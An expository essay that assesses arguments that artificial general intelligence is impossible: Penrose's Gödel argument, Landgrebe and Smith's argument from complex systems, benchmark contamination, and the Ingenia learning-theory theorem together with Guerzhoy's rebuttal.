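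### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a true sentence, G(F), that F cannot prove. G(F) amounts to the statement that F is consistent, so F cannot prove its own consistency.

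Penrose's argument concerns computations that never stop, such as a search for an even number whose square is odd. Suppose that a procedure A is meant to identify such computations. Given two numbers p and n, it stops only once it has established that program number p runs forever on input n. Now consider the program that takes a single number n and runs A on the pair (n, n). It must appear somewhere in the list of all programs, say as number k. Running program k on input k therefore means running A on the pair (k, k). If this computation stopped, A would have established that it runs forever, which would be false. So if A never makes a mistake, the computation runs forever and A never establishes that it does. But anyone who knows that A makes no mistakes can follow this reasoning and conclude that the computation runs forever.

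Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem in 1961 that the mind is not a machine, and Penrose developed the argument in two books. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a person's mathematical reasoning.
2. F is sound.
3. The person can see that F is sound.
4. The person can therefore see that G(F) is true.
5. F cannot prove G(F).
6. So F does not capture all of the person's reasoning.

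The weak point is the third step. Chalmers (1995) observes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F might be as complicated as a whole brain, and that there is no reason to think people could tell whether such a system is consistent just by examining it. Penrose's own conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* is the more careful claim that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers agrees, but mathematicians could still rely on a sound algorithm that no one can know to be sound.

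Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that F must consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would recognise each of their own axioms as true and each rule as valid. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain or a neural network doesn't contain a set of axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct one that yields the same theorems, but its rules may be as hard to understand as the original network.

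Penrose (1996) grants that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but considers it far-fetched. He argues that our remote ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so natural selection could not have given them an algorithm that is sound even there. He thinks selection instead favoured a general quality of understanding. That is plausible, but he then assumes that this quality is not computational, which is what his argument is supposed to prove. A program for general reasoning could also have helped our ancestors hunt and later proved useful for mathematics.

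Penrose adds that if engineers ever built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that had produced it, however complicated the result. But they could know those procedures without knowing that all the robot's conclusions were true. The developers of a language model, for example, know its training method and the value of every parameter, yet they cannot guarantee that its answers are true.

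### Whether people can know that their own reasoning is sound

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers considers much stronger because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician reasons as follows. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my methods of proof. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, that assumption is true, so F′ is also sound and its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. F′ cannot prove G(F′), but I have just derived it using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. I can therefore do something that F′ cannot, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any formal system.

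Chalmers traces the contradiction to the claim "my methods are sound". Using an idea he credits to Daryl McCullough, he proves that this claim leads to a contradiction even for a mind that is not a program. His proof concerns a reasoner that can do arithmetic, knows what it believes, can draw simple logical conclusions and is certain that its beliefs never contradict each other. Gödel's technique yields a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it believes S, and also that it does not, because that follows from S. Since it is certain that its beliefs never contradict each other, it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion implies S, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself.

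This proof does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. If Penrose's premises lead to a contradiction whether or not we assume that people are programs, the contradiction cannot show that people are not programs. The argument therefore proves too much, in the sense given in the first section. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know beyond all doubt that they are.

Penrose replies that self-trust is safe if it covers only a limited class of statements. He imagines a reasoner that announces every true statement that a particular computation never stops, and nothing else. It can privately be certain of its own reliability without contradiction, because S is not a statement of that kind and the reasoner never has to announce it. This reasoner is not a program, since no program could produce all the truths of this kind without also producing falsehoods.

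The reply answers Chalmers's contradiction well, but it doesn't establish the premise Penrose needs. If a reasoner is a program, then "this program never wrongly announces that a computation runs forever" is a statement of the permitted kind, because it is equivalent to saying that a search for such a mistake never stops. By Gödel's theorem, a sound program that can do arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. If people could prove it about themselves, Penrose would have a strong case that they are not programs. But a person who is merely confident, after a long record of correct results, is in the same position as a reliable program. Mathematicians clearly have this confidence, and it is hard to see what would show that they have anything more.

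Mathematicians also make mistakes. The logician Gottlob Frege built a foundation for mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable and that his argument concerns an idealised mathematician. He also warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But someone can doubt that people can prove their own reasoning sound and still believe that it is. Science needs mathematics to be reliable, but so far it has worked without a guarantee of that reliability.

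The appeal to an ideal also weakens the argument as a case against AGI, because a machine only has to match actual people. Penrose allows that it may seem "not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he finds it hard to explain how they would then recognise the ideal. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person ever says is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose countered that storing answers to every possible question would take an exponentially larger memory, and that the programmer would need understanding to fill it. That is a fair criticism of stored answers, but Gödel's theorem implies only that a sound program will miss some truths, and these could all be truths that no human being will ever reach.

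A program can even use Gödel's theorem. It can add G(F) to F as a new axiom, find the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, add that too, and so on. Continuing beyond infinitely many additions requires increasingly complicated ways of counting, and at some point people can't follow them either. Chalmers suggests that the argument has force only at that stage, far from everyday mathematics.

Penrose expects a future theory that unites quantum and classical physics to be uncomputable, and he suspects that the brain uses the physics it would describe in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Guerzhoy notes that on this view thinking may still be computation in some sense, but not the kind a Turing machine performs. But Penrose acknowledges that the theory "has yet to be discovered", so no known law of physics supports the argument. He also wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled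 robot could converse as fluently as the robot mathematician in his book. Language models now discuss Gödel's theorem with ease. Penrose's proof did not rely on his expectation about robots, but the failure of that expectation makes his conclusion less plausible.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith presented their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in October 2026. They are materialists and do not rely on Gödel or on undiscovered physics. Their reasoning is roughly this:

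1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past are not an adequate sample of what they will do.
3. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, whether by writing down equations or by training a neural network.
4. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
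5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

A "complex" system, in the technical sense used here, takes in energy from outside, has changing parts and boundaries, behaves differently depending on context, and has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith contrast such systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They accept that models can partly imitate complex systems. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare any machine imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly imitates the actual weather.

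### Ergodicity and a gamble that most players lose

A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic because one person who tosses it a million times gets about half heads, and so do a million people who each toss it once.

Now suppose that half the coins in a drawer have two heads and half have two tails, and that each person draws one coin and keeps tossing it. Across all the people, half the tosses still come up heads, but each person gets only heads or only tails, so the process is not ergodic. Formally, an invariant set is a set of states that the process never enters or leaves, and a process is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1. In the drawer example, "holding a two-headed coin" is an invariant set with probability one half.

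Landgrebe and Smith take a more interesting example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The mean factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent. For players who start with 100:

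| Rounds played | Mean wealth of all players | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high mean, while almost everyone else heads towards zero, so the mean is a very poor predictor of any one player's future.

Yet the rule of this gamble is easy to learn. Dividing a player's wealth after each round by their wealth before it gives a series of 1.5s and 0.6s, and this series is ergodic. From a record of one player's 1,000 rounds, a program could learn both factors exactly and usually estimate their probabilities to within about three percentage points. It could then work out that most players will end up with almost nothing. Neither the program nor a person could predict the next round. So a process can be non-ergodic in one quantity and still follow a simple rule that a program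 can learn from past data.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this point. They answer that the example is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. That may be true of some systems, but if the argument depends on missing patterns, non-ergodicity alone no longer rules out an adequate model. Landgrebe and Smith would also need separate evidence that intelligent behaviour has no stable patterns sufficient for learning it. They concede that language models capture mostly correct syntax, so at least some of the patterns in human behaviour are learnable.

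Landgrebe and Smith's link between ergodicity and machine learning has a similar gap. The usual mathematical guarantee that a trained model will do well on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same distribution as the training data. They are right that the guarantee lapses when the distribution changes, but a model can still do well without it. For example, a program that has learned the rule for addition from short numbers can also add long ones, even if its training data contained none. Whether a model learns such a rule or something more superficial depends on the model, the data and the training method.

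People also have to rely on the past in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But the brain is a physical system shaped by evolution and experience. If past data could never prepare a system for new situations, it would be hard to explain why people cope with them. If people cope by some means other than an adequate model, one would need to explain why a machine could not use those means too.

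### Matching people without modelling a brain

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to the assumption that building AGI means modelling the human brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Two programs, for example, can sort the same list correctly by different methods. Simulation is enough for AGI, and since people differ, its results only have to fall within the human range and don't have to be perfect. A self-driving car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

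Rapaport thinks partial models may even be an advantage. Every creature ignores most of its surroundings, because it couldn't act if it took in everything. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need to know about individual atoms of gas, and most of that information would be a distraction.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument does not depend on perfection because, they say, people cannot model even a parrot's response to a new situation at any level of exactness. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but not the objection that a machine could match human performance by other means.

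Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot": the logical claim that no mathematical method for modelling complex systems could ever exist, and the epistemic claim that nobody now knows one. Landgrebe and Smith make the logical claim and compare it to Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but they offer no comparable proof. Instead they discuss the failures of existing methods and cite physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunters could not have imagined calculus either. He thinks the argument shows at most that statistical learning by neural networks is not enough by itself. That would matter a great deal to whether scaling alone is enough, but it is a much weaker conclusion than that no program could match human intelligence.

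Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds an ambiguity in the claim that people cope with complex systems. If coping means doing as well as they could with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, they don't cope. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they can't predict the weather, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but programs can follow rules of thumb too.

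Simon compares modelling a brain to modelling a hurricane. No simulation can predict far in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but it can still produce a realistic hurricane. Likewise, a program that could not predict one person's choices might still be as intelligent as people in general.

Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to the argument from Deutsch's principle. They are right that the principle is unproven. They are also right that nobody could measure the initial state of the roughly 10^26 particles in a brain, but that makes copying a particular brain infeasible, not mathematically impossible, and they say themselves that the dynamics of a complex system might be computable if one knew them. Their third reply is that even an exact simulation of a brain could not predict an open environment. Real brains can't either, and an exact simulation would be as intelligent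 as the original.

The remaining claim is that nobody will ever obtain a suitable program. But engineers can build a system without fully understanding it, and nobody writes down the rules that a language model learns in training. Evolution produced intelligent animals without any mathematical model. One can still doubt that training will ever achieve as much, but that doubt is a forecast rather than a proof. Landgrebe and Smith's wording also suggests a forecast, since they write that they "do not think" people can create the mathematics required.

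### Contaminated tests and new theorems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising test scores, which many people take as evidence that machines are becoming generally intelligent, come from unreliable tests. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. Leading models reached nearly 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. They report that OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop publishing its results on this subset. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the public problems and solutions had ended up in the training data.

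Memorised solutions make a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. The 59.4 percent figure covers only problems that a model had failed, so it is not an estimate for the whole test.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, includes private software that models are unlikely to have seen. When it appeared, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while similar models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new problems are also longer and harder, which explains part of the difference. They also concede that a faulty test makes a score poor evidence of an ability but does not show that the ability is missing.

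They go further and predict that machines will fail tests that developers keep renewing and that models cannot have trained on, because they think no machine can handle a sequence of tokens that its training data did not contain. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this. A forgotten paper might contain the answer to an obscure problem, but not to a famous one that specialists have worked on for decades.

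At least one result from 2026 meets this standard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, so the model cannot have memorised a published proof of the new one. Its near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that it can do more than repeat memorised answers.

The model had certainly been trained on the relevant definitions and techniques, which human mathematicians also study. But memorised answers cannot explain its part in a new proof, and the prediction about unfamiliar sequences is false as stated. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and proof checkers that locate errors exactly, whereas a conversation or a playground full of children has neither. That would be a reasonable defence of a narrower claim, but it would mean that novelty alone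 does not put a problem beyond machines. The new proof does not refute the claim about an ideal mathematician in the argument from Gödel's theorem, but it makes it harder to maintain that real mathematicians have a kind of insight that programs lack.

The proof is stronger evidence against claims about every program than it is for scaling alone. One program that contributes to new mathematics, however its developers built it, is enough to refute the claim that no program can. But Astra's training went beyond pretraining, so the result is consistent with the view that next-word prediction on a fixed body of text could never lead to a new theorem.

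## Whether human-like behaviour can be learned from examples in feasible time

Even if a program with human-level intelligence exists, developers have to find it through training, with limited examples and computation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no machine-learning method, present or future, can find in a realistic amount of time a program that behaves like a human. The paper calls this result the Ingenia theorem. It belongs to learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples and how much time a learner needs.

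### Why every learner needs assumptions

Suppose each case a learner meets has 50 yes-or-no features, such as symptoms, and the right answer is also yes or no. There are 2^50 possible cases, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If the rule connecting features to answers is completely arbitrary, knowing the answers to some cases doesn't help with the others. A learner that had been given the answers to a trillion different cases would know less than 0.1 percent of all the answers and have to guess the rest.

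In the simplest version of the no-free-lunch theorems, if every possible yes-or-no function counts equally, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right on average. This is because, for any unseen case, the functions can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that case. The two agree on every example the learner has seen, so the learner gives the same answer under both and is right under exactly one.

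Now suppose the rule is a linear threshold function. Each feature has a weight, and the answer is yes if the weights of the features present add up to more than some threshold, as in a medical risk score. There are still 2^50 cases, but 50 weights and a threshold determine all the answers. A learner can choose the boundary that separates the yes cases from the no cases by the widest margin. At most 51 examples determine that boundary, and removing any other example does not change it. Suppose the learner trains on m examples and is then tested on one more from the same source. It can make an error only if the new case is one of the 51 or fewer that determine the boundary for all m + 1 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the chance of an error is at most 51/(m + 1). With 5,099 examples, that is at most 1 percent, and a computer can find the boundary quickly.

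The second learner succeeds because it assumes the right kind of rule. This assumption is an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no inductive bias suits every problem, but they leave open whether one suits the problems people face. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a set of lecture notes, lists the theorems among the results that pessimists combine to claim that AGI is impossible. But a machine could match people without learning arbitrary functions of 50 features, since people can't learn them either.

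Having enough examples doesn't guarantee success, because finding a rule that fits them may take too long. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gives extreme cases, assuming that certain hard problems take exponential time. For any chosen power of n, such as n^5 or n^10, where n is the number of features, there are kinds of rule that a learner with unlimited time could learn from only a few examples, while every fast learner would need a number of examples that grows like that power. The Ingenia theorem also concerns the time needed to find a rule, assuming that the engineer has good data and that a rule exists.

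### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of what people do in different situations. They define the task with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits |
| b | A behaviour, written as a string of m bits |
| D | The distribution from which the engineer draws pairs of situations and behaviours |
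| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | The behaviours that a human might show in situation s |
| A | The algorithm that training produces; A(s) is its behaviour in situation s |
| L_A | A program for A |
| K | The length of the longest program that fits in the engineer's memory |
| ε(n) | How far above chance A must perform |
| δ(n) | How likely training must be to succeed |

Given K and a way to draw samples from D, the engineer must find a program L_A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

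Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the share of possible behaviours that would be human-like, so it is the score of an algorithm that acts at random.

The functions ε and δ only have to be non-negligible, which means that, for some fixed d, both are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, situations are n = 1,000 bits long, and ε and δ are both 1/n. An algorithm then passes even if training fails 999 times out of 1,000, as long as the successful run behaves like a human 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

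The engineer also gets data without errors or irrelevant detail, and can use any method. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so some suitable algorithm must exist, and that every candidate algorithm is fast. Real engineers have none of these guarantees, so Van Rooij and colleagues regard the real problem as at least as hard as this idealised one.

The engineer may also use new architectures and learning rules, so if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out far more than scaling. The only restriction is that the engineer's data must be samples of what people do, so the formal problem does not cover reinforcement learning.

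### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples from a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a size limit k. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
2. No program of size at most k is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

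The task is to determine which of the two cases holds. (This δ is unrelated to δ(n) above.) With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, the best program in the second case is right at most about 50.00000003 percent of the time, so the gap between the cases is nearly as large as it can be.

Even so, Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Hirahara's proof uses randomness to convert another problem into this one, so calling this one intractable requires an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that even fast algorithms that use random numbers and are occasionally wrong can't solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Like P ≠ NP, this is widely believed but unproved. *Respect the P v NP Problem*,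 a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats the P versus NP question as open.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It would then be possible to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
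2. Run M on samples to obtain an algorithm A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat many times and keep the algorithm with the best score.
5. If that algorithm does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a small probability of producing an algorithm that beats chance, and enough runs make one success almost certain. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance by more than a negligible amount, M cannot produce one that does, however often it runs. With the earlier figures of 50.1 percent accuracy and one success in 1,000, about 7,000 runs leave less than a 0.1 percent risk that all of them fail. Testing each result on 40 million fresh samples reliably distinguishes 50.1 percent from 50 percent. The numbers of runs and samples are large,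 but they grow only polynomially with n. A fast M would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such M can exist.

The reasoning is valid for a method that must work on every distribution an efficient process can generate. But Hirahara's hard cases depend on a tight limit on program size. Each perfect program in them computes a parity, which means checking whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit. Writing out a parity rule takes about one bit for each input bit, so the size limit in these cases must be below roughly the length of the input. An engineer with room for a program slightly longer than one input could therefore solve the cases the proof relies on. A 3,000-character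 page of text takes 24,000 bits at 8 bits a character, while Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take over a trillion bits at 16 bits each.

Removing the size limit probably doesn't make learning easy in general. The evidence comes from cryptography. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, so no efficient learner can predict it with a program of any practical size. Hirahara describes a serious obstacle to deriving the same conclusion from NP-hardness.

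### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "at best decoys". Their main concern is for cognitive science, where they worry that researchers who treat trained models as theories of the mind will get a distorted picture of it. They want to use computation to analyse theories instead of trying to build minds.

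They apply the conclusion to single abilities too, including language, reasoning and perception. If engineers could feasibly build and combine all the parts of human cognition, building the whole would be feasible too, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. They attribute the apparent success of existing systems to weak tests and to a habit of treating "better than the last system" as "accurate". They write that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem.

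That last claim is hard to accept. Suppose a behaviour is a written reply of 100 characters. Hardly any random string of that length is a sensible reply to anything, so the chance level is practically zero, and a model that replied sensibly 1 percent of the time would beat chance by almost a full percentage point. Chatbots do far better than that. The theorem also implies nothing about how they perform on situations of any particular size, because "non-negligible" is defined only by what happens once n is large enough.

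*A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) discusses a more general form of this objection, which is that complexity theory studies how the computation a problem requires grows as the problem gets larger without limit, while human intelligence and computers are finite. An intractable problem can therefore still be manageable at every size anyone needs. Tractability doesn't guarantee that a problem can be solved in practice either, since the time required might grow like n^100. A proof that AGI is infeasible would need estimates of how complex real situations are and how much computation they would demand, and the Ingenia theorem provides neither.

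### Guerzhoy's reply

The main error is that D has two meanings, as Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

In van Rooij and colleagues' description of the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that an efficient process can generate. The proof starts from the assumption that M can learn human behaviour, and then runs M on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no connection with human behaviour. That assumption doesn't imply that M would work on those data. If M learned human behaviour well and failed on everything else, there would be no contradiction.

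The appendix to the original paper does require M to work for every distribution, and with that requirement the proof is valid. But the theorem then means only that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program can produce. Guerzhoy points out that this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, which founded modern learning theory. The theorem does not support the paper's conclusion that human-like behaviour cannot be learned efficiently, because a method that fails on some patterns could still learn that one.

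To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether programs can recognise what is in a picture. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are their labels, the same steps lead to the conclusion that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012.

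Guerzhoy's second example is the task of saying whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is a linear threshold function of the pixels, like the risk score above, and it is easy to learn for pictures of any size. The proof would apply to it just as well. The example therefore avoids an objection that a defender could raise about ImageNet, that it is one finite collection and success on it might be a fluke that would not extend to larger and more complicated pictures.

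The mistake also undermines the claim to have found a lower bound. Perfect data and a low passing mark make the engineer's task easier than in real life, but requiring the method to work on any distribution makes it harder, possibly by far more. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

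### Obstacles to repairing the proof

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to this, the first being that "human-like" has no mathematical definition. A reduction from a known hard problem needs an exact description of the distribution to be learned, and nobody has one for human behaviour. Human behaviour does have a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and the scenes people look at have the regularities of natural images. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that an efficient process can generate their distributions, but that condition still admits distributions quite unlike anything people do, such as one that consists mostly of ungrammatical strings or the outputs of a cryptographic scrambling function.

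One possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. A person could encrypt messages by hand, so human behaviour includes outputs that no efficient learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would have to write down the intermediate steps. If the training data contain those steps, learning may be much easier. The data might even include a Python program for the same algorithm, so the learner would not need to infer it from inputs and outputs. If the data leave out the steps and the secret key, the task is impossible, but it is also a strange thing to demand, because another person could not predict the encrypted message either. A machine that failed would therefore not fall short of human ability.

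Inductive bias is a further obstacle to proving that human-like behaviour can't be learned in feasible time. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture, are especially easy to train on natural images, and some other design may suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a design, but no theorem shows that none exists.

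No theorem of the usual kind could show this for one fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm A generates human-like behaviour. If A has an efficient program that fits in memory, one "learning method" is to ignore the data and print that program. This method is fast and always succeeds, although nobody knows how to write it. Complexity theorists rule out such trivial solutions by requiring one method to handle a whole family of problems, which is why Hirahara's result covers so many distributions. In practice, AGI is hard to build because nobody knows A in advance. To prove a limit, a critic would have to show that finding A, or a training method that leads to it, takes too long, even given everything people already know about brains, language and learning.

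### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article warning psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants or theories. Van Rooij summarised the claim in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition and that, even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close".

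This claim is stronger than the 2024 conclusion, which was about the next few decades. Even if the proof were sound, "never" would not follow from intractability, because an intractable problem can be solvable at the sizes that matter. The article relies on the earlier theorem without answering Guerzhoy's objection, and its authors do not seem to have published a direct reply to him. Some of their advice to psychologists still holds without the theorem. For instance, they point out that tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain the tides, so a model can predict what people do without explaining why.

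### What evolution shows

Guerzhoy separately argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. If he had to choose, he would believe that P = NP, since doubt about P ≠ NP is only somewhat uncommon. He concludes that people who accept the physical account of human origins may be begging the question when they use P ≠ NP to show that machines cannot reach human-level language.

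One success does not show that the general problem is easy (see the first section), so it is compatible with P ≠ NP. But this gives the critics little support, because AI developers need to succeed in only one case.

Evolution produced human-level minds, but it could not plausibly have done so by blind guessing. Suppose that 10^40 organisms, mostly microbes, have lived in the almost four billion years of life on Earth, and that a human-level mind required just 1,000 of the human genome's roughly six billion bits to take one exact pattern. A random genome would have one chance in 2^1000, or about one in 10^301, of having that pattern. After 10^40 attempts, the chance of success would still be only about one in 10^261. Many different genomes might have worked, but that does not make blind guessing plausible. Natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, which works only if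 useful intermediate steps lead most of the way. So the problem evolution solved must have had structure that a search could exploit.

That does not make the search feasible for engineers. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects to a similar argument, that evolution shows it must be easy to work out how proteins fold. It argues that evolution had no limit on computation, so its success does not show that an algorithm with such a limit could do the same. On this view, deep learning predicts protein shapes well because evolution had already narrowed down and optimised the proteins it learns from. This is a good objection to inferring that minds take little computation to evolve. But the same reasoning gives some grounds for optimism about training on language. Human text is also the product of long biological and cultural selection, and a model that learns from it does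 not have to repeat all of that process.

There is also a selection effect, which Guerzhoy acknowledges. Even if intelligence evolved on just one planet in 10^20, that planet's inhabitants would find that it had evolved on theirs, so humanity's existence is weak evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Crows and octopuses are better evidence that some of the steps are not extremely rare, because both became good at solving problems on branches of the evolutionary tree far from our own.

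Evolution is a poor counterexample to the Ingenia theorem because it did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Children are a better one, since they acquire adult behaviour in perhaps 20 years, partly by observing other people. At least one kind of physical learner can therefore do it in feasible time. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children are born with much of what they need and learn by acting as well as watching. Both points are true, and they would support a claim that language models lack the right inductive bias or the right data. But that claim would be about particular learners, and the theorem is supposed to cover every possible learner.

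### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every instance of it unless P = NP, but many instances may still be easy. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The general problem is NP-hard, and 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 tours. Yet Gwern Branwen reports in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

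These results do not contradict the theory. Distances between real places obey constraints. For example, a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct. If the distances were arbitrary, no fast method could guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. Guerzhoy gives another example, the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. It is NP-complete in general, but easy when each condition involves at most two of the values. So we cannot tell whether a particular instance is hard just from knowing that the problem is NP-hard.

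Branwen lists several ways around a worst-case result, including accepting approximate answers and specialising in the inputs that actually occur. Accepting approximate answers does not get around the Ingenia theorem, which already accepts approximations barely better than chance. Its success criterion is also an average over situations, so an algorithm may fail badly on some of them. The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires one method to cope with every distribution, including the most awkward. Specialising is therefore the relevant way around it, and developers do this when they design a model for language. Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that machines could outdo people without solving every hard problem, since they would only need better imperfect shortcuts than the ones evolution gave us.

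Some problems do seem to be hard in typical cases. Secure encryption depends on them, since a code that is easy to break for most keys is useless even if a few keys are safe. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP guarantees that such problems exist. Complexity theorists call an imaginary world "Heuristica" if some problems there are hard in the worst case but all of them are easy on average. In *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima found that if problems with quickly checkable solutions are easy on average, a fast learner can learn any pattern that a small circuit computes, on any distribution an efficient process can generate. Learning would therefore be feasible in Heuristica even though P ≠ NP. Showing that learning is infeasible without a tight limit on program size will thus probably require more than P ≠ NP, such as the assumption that secure codes exist.

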